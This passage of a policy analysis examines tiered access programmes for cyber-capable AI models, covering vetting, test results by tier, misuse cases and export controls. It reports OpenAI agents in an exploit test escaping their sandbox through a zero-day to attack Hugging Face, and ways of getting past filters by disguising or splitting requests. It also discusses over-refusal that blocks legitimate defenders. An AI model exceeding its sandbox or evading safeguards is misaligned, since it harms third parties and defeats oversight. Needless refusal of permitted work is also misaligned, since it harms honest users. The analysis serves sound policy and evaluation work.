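Glasswing's original design would have excluded him, since he neither owned the code nor worked for an organisation that did. But the licence check didn't test his intentions, so a dishonest person with a genuine licence could have passed it too. Fernholz noted that some limits might be sensible for this reason. Justicz thinks OpenAI has recently "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding flaws, though this is one user's impression and he gave no measurements. If he is right, OpenAI has compensated for an easy identity check by weakening the model, which makes it less useful to honest members as well as dishonest ones.

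Justicz spent about $5,000 of his own money on subscriptions and usage to find several exploitable flaws. Few volunteers would spend that much. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. The figures count different things, but they suggest that the programmes still reach only a few per cent of the people they are meant for.

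### What the tests of the tiers measured

Anthropic tested its access tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Help Net Security reported that Opus 5.5 tried each challenge five times at each level of access. The safeguards stopped all 50 trials at the first prompt for an ordinary customer. They stopped 46 at some point with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access.

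OpenAI tested models on requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often each model completed a request.

| Level of access | Anthropic: attack exercises completed by Opus 5.5 | OpenAI: advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 0 of 50 | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Lower tier | 4 of 50 (Defense) | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol in Blue) |
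| Upper tier | 34 of 50 (Red Team) | 57.3% (GPT-5.5-Cyber), later 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |
| No safeguards | 67.6% | Not reported |

The 68% result with Red Team Access is practically the same as the figure that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. So once Anthropic approves a Red Team member, its filters do little to limit attacks of this kind. Protection then depends on choosing members well, monitoring them, and blocking the few actions that remain forbidden, such as deploying ransomware.

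A refusal in either test is hard to interpret because honest testers and criminals ask for the same things. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that reads the login cookies saved by a browser. A company's own attack team might use it to check the company's defences, and a thief would use it to take over accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it. Refusing prevents misuse if the request comes from a thief and blocks useful work if it comes from an authorised tester, but the test counts both the same way.

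OpenAI's figures show that its earlier safeguards got in the way of people it had already vetted. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved specialists, failed to complete almost 43% of advanced requests. Researchers complained of persistent refusals, and OpenAI trained the next model to refuse less.

The lower tiers add almost nothing in these tests, which consist of work that those tiers are not supposed to allow. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, analyse malicious software and check patches. Justicz found the Ubuntu flaw with Blue access, even though that access adds only half a percentage point in OpenAI's test. In another OpenAI test, where a model has to find flaws and write good reports about them, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. People who search for flaws and don't need to build attacks may therefore lose little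 by being kept out of the upper tier.

The tests are also weak evidence about determined attackers. The prompts seem to have made their purpose obvious, since Anthropic's filters immediately stopped every ordinary trial. A criminal would disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking parts. The technique that led to the June suspension of Fable 5 looked even more harmless. Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

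Repeated attempts could also raise the risk. Four of the 50 trials succeeded, and if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk is probably smaller, because filters that block a challenge once are likely to block it again, and repeated blocks may draw attention to the account. All four trials that got past the Defense filters succeeded, while a third of the unblocked Red Team trials failed, so the filters may have missed mainly the easier challenges.

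### The cost of refusing honest users

Even a very accurate filter can block more defenders than attackers. Suppose 10,000 people use a model for security work and ten of them are criminals. A filter that blocks 99% of criminals and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would block about ten criminals and about 100 honest users. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever honest users greatly outnumber criminals. The share of honest work a filter blocks therefore matters as much as the share of attacks it blocks. The published tests of the tiers don't report the share of honest work blocked.

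There are signs that safeguards have blocked a large share of legitimate security work. In August all the leading models were frequently refusing requests from many defenders, according to Axios. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might turn away some legitimate work. Anthropic expected its later model Opus 5 to interrupt users about 85% less often than Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported. Better filters may explain some of that reduction, but Anthropic had also avoided training Opus 5 on attack tasks, so the model may have needed fewer restrictions.

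A refusal does the most harm in an emergency. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes how its writer ran into Claude's blocks while studying a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, and then applied for verified access. Anthropic now aims to answer such applications within two days, which is slow when a worm is spreading, so security teams would do better to apply before they need access. Even approved members can expect some mistaken blocks, according to Anthropic's help page.

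### Misuse and stolen access

The publicly known cases involve people who got round the vetting, not approved members who used a programme for attacks. In April a small group gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's habits. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but had been using it since its release and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating.

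Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminal and espionage operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no attacks that used Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse case involving either was illicit distillation (training another model on their answers). This is reassuring, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and the period ended before it opened Mythos models to applicants in October.

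One of the attackers stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. Members must replace their keys every seven days, so a stolen key would stop working within a week. The plan to end the use of long-lived keys in Defense Access on 15 December should shorten that time further.

Another case suggests that a good record does not prove good intentions. An attacker who broke into companies and extorted money from them also claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims for reporting flaws. If the claim is true, the attacker could have presented those rewards as evidence of honest research. Anthropic also asks some applicants for professional certificates, which are better evidence of skill and employment than of motive. In a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse up to March 2026, Anthropic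 reported that the most dangerous users no longer stood out for their technical skill, but for how well they organised AI tools to work together.

Identity checks are still useful because they make it harder for a banned user to return under another name and give investigators someone to look for. They work best against people who fear being caught, which may not include a foreign intelligence service using another person's documents.

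### Accidents involving the models

Vetting users does not prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking an exploit-building test, and no outsider had asked them to attack anything. The test environment had no direct internet access, but according to OpenAI, the agents found a zero-day in a program that supplied software packages to the environment and used it to reach the internet.

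OpenAI reported the flaw to the program's maker, deactivated and encrypted a model involved in the accident, and cut off its researchers' access to that model. It also imposed stricter controls that slowed its own research, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted. Because of the accident, OpenAI also gave Hugging Face, one of the victims, a place in its trusted access programme.

Defenders who use these models on their own systems run a similar risk, and the less restricted versions refuse fewer requests. OpenAI advises members to run security work in isolated environments, to state exactly which systems the model may touch, and to use a setting that sends risky actions to a separate review before they happen. These precautions take time and skill, so they will be easier for large security teams than for the small utilities OpenAI wants to help.

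The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in Fortune (2026) that outsiders need to see more of what happens inside AI companies before something goes wrong, not only afterwards.

### Who decides who is a defender

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to choose members themselves. They know what their models can do and can monitor their use, and no public body was ready to choose members in April. But the companies also profit from the choice. Axios observed in June that selective access lets them sell dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers, at a time when both companies were considering listing on the stock market.

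Deciding who gets access also affects competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, unlike rival security firms. Anthropic sells its own scanning product, so some applicants are its competitors. This doesn't prove favouritism, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic treats rivals fairly because it keeps most members' names private. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic judges the second application too.

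The US government probably knows more than either company about hostile states, which is a good reason to consult it about power grids and bank transfers. But it also carries out attacks, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries, according to Chatham House. An agency that uses software flaws in its own operations has a reason to want some of them left unfixed. Foreign organisations may be uncomfortable that Anthropic works with the US government to review them for its most trusted tier.

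The June order showed how much power the government could exercise without new legislation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export. In three earlier opinions, still on its website, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

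Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government never published the order. The government's conditions for lifting the restrictions were not much clearer. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to steps that would make Fable 5 harder to misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the talks as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. Defenders in Paris or Delhi could not have known from these statements what would protect their access if the government imposed restrictions again.

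Chatham House, a London policy institute, criticised the restrictions for shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes, whose tests help everyone understand the risks. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. It has a commercial reason to prefer predictable rules, but the defenders who rely on its models would also benefit from them. The present arrangement can change overnight on evidence that outsiders cannot examine, which is a greater weakness than government involvement itself.

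### What would settle the question

Anthropic and OpenAI could test the tiers on defensive work as well as attacks. Experienced defenders could supply several hundred real tasks, such as checking a patch or analysing malicious software, and independent testers could record how often each tier refuses them and how much time defenders lose to each refusal. Other testers would pose as criminals with approved accounts, disguise their requests and try repeatedly. A tier that completed nearly all the defensive tasks and few of the disguised requests would show that access can be limited without greatly hindering defenders.

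The companies could also publish how many applications they receive, approve and reject, and how long applicants wait, by country, sector and size of organisation. If small hospitals that applied were rejected far more often than large technology companies, the rules would be excluding them. If hardly any small hospitals applied, the obstacle would more likely be money, staff or not knowing about the scheme. These totals would not reveal any member's name.

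The useful facts about misuse are how many approved accounts each company has suspended, why, and how long the first harmful act went undiscovered. An auditor with access to the private records could check whether the company treated a sample of rejected applicants and suspended members, including any competitors, differently from similar applicants it had accepted.
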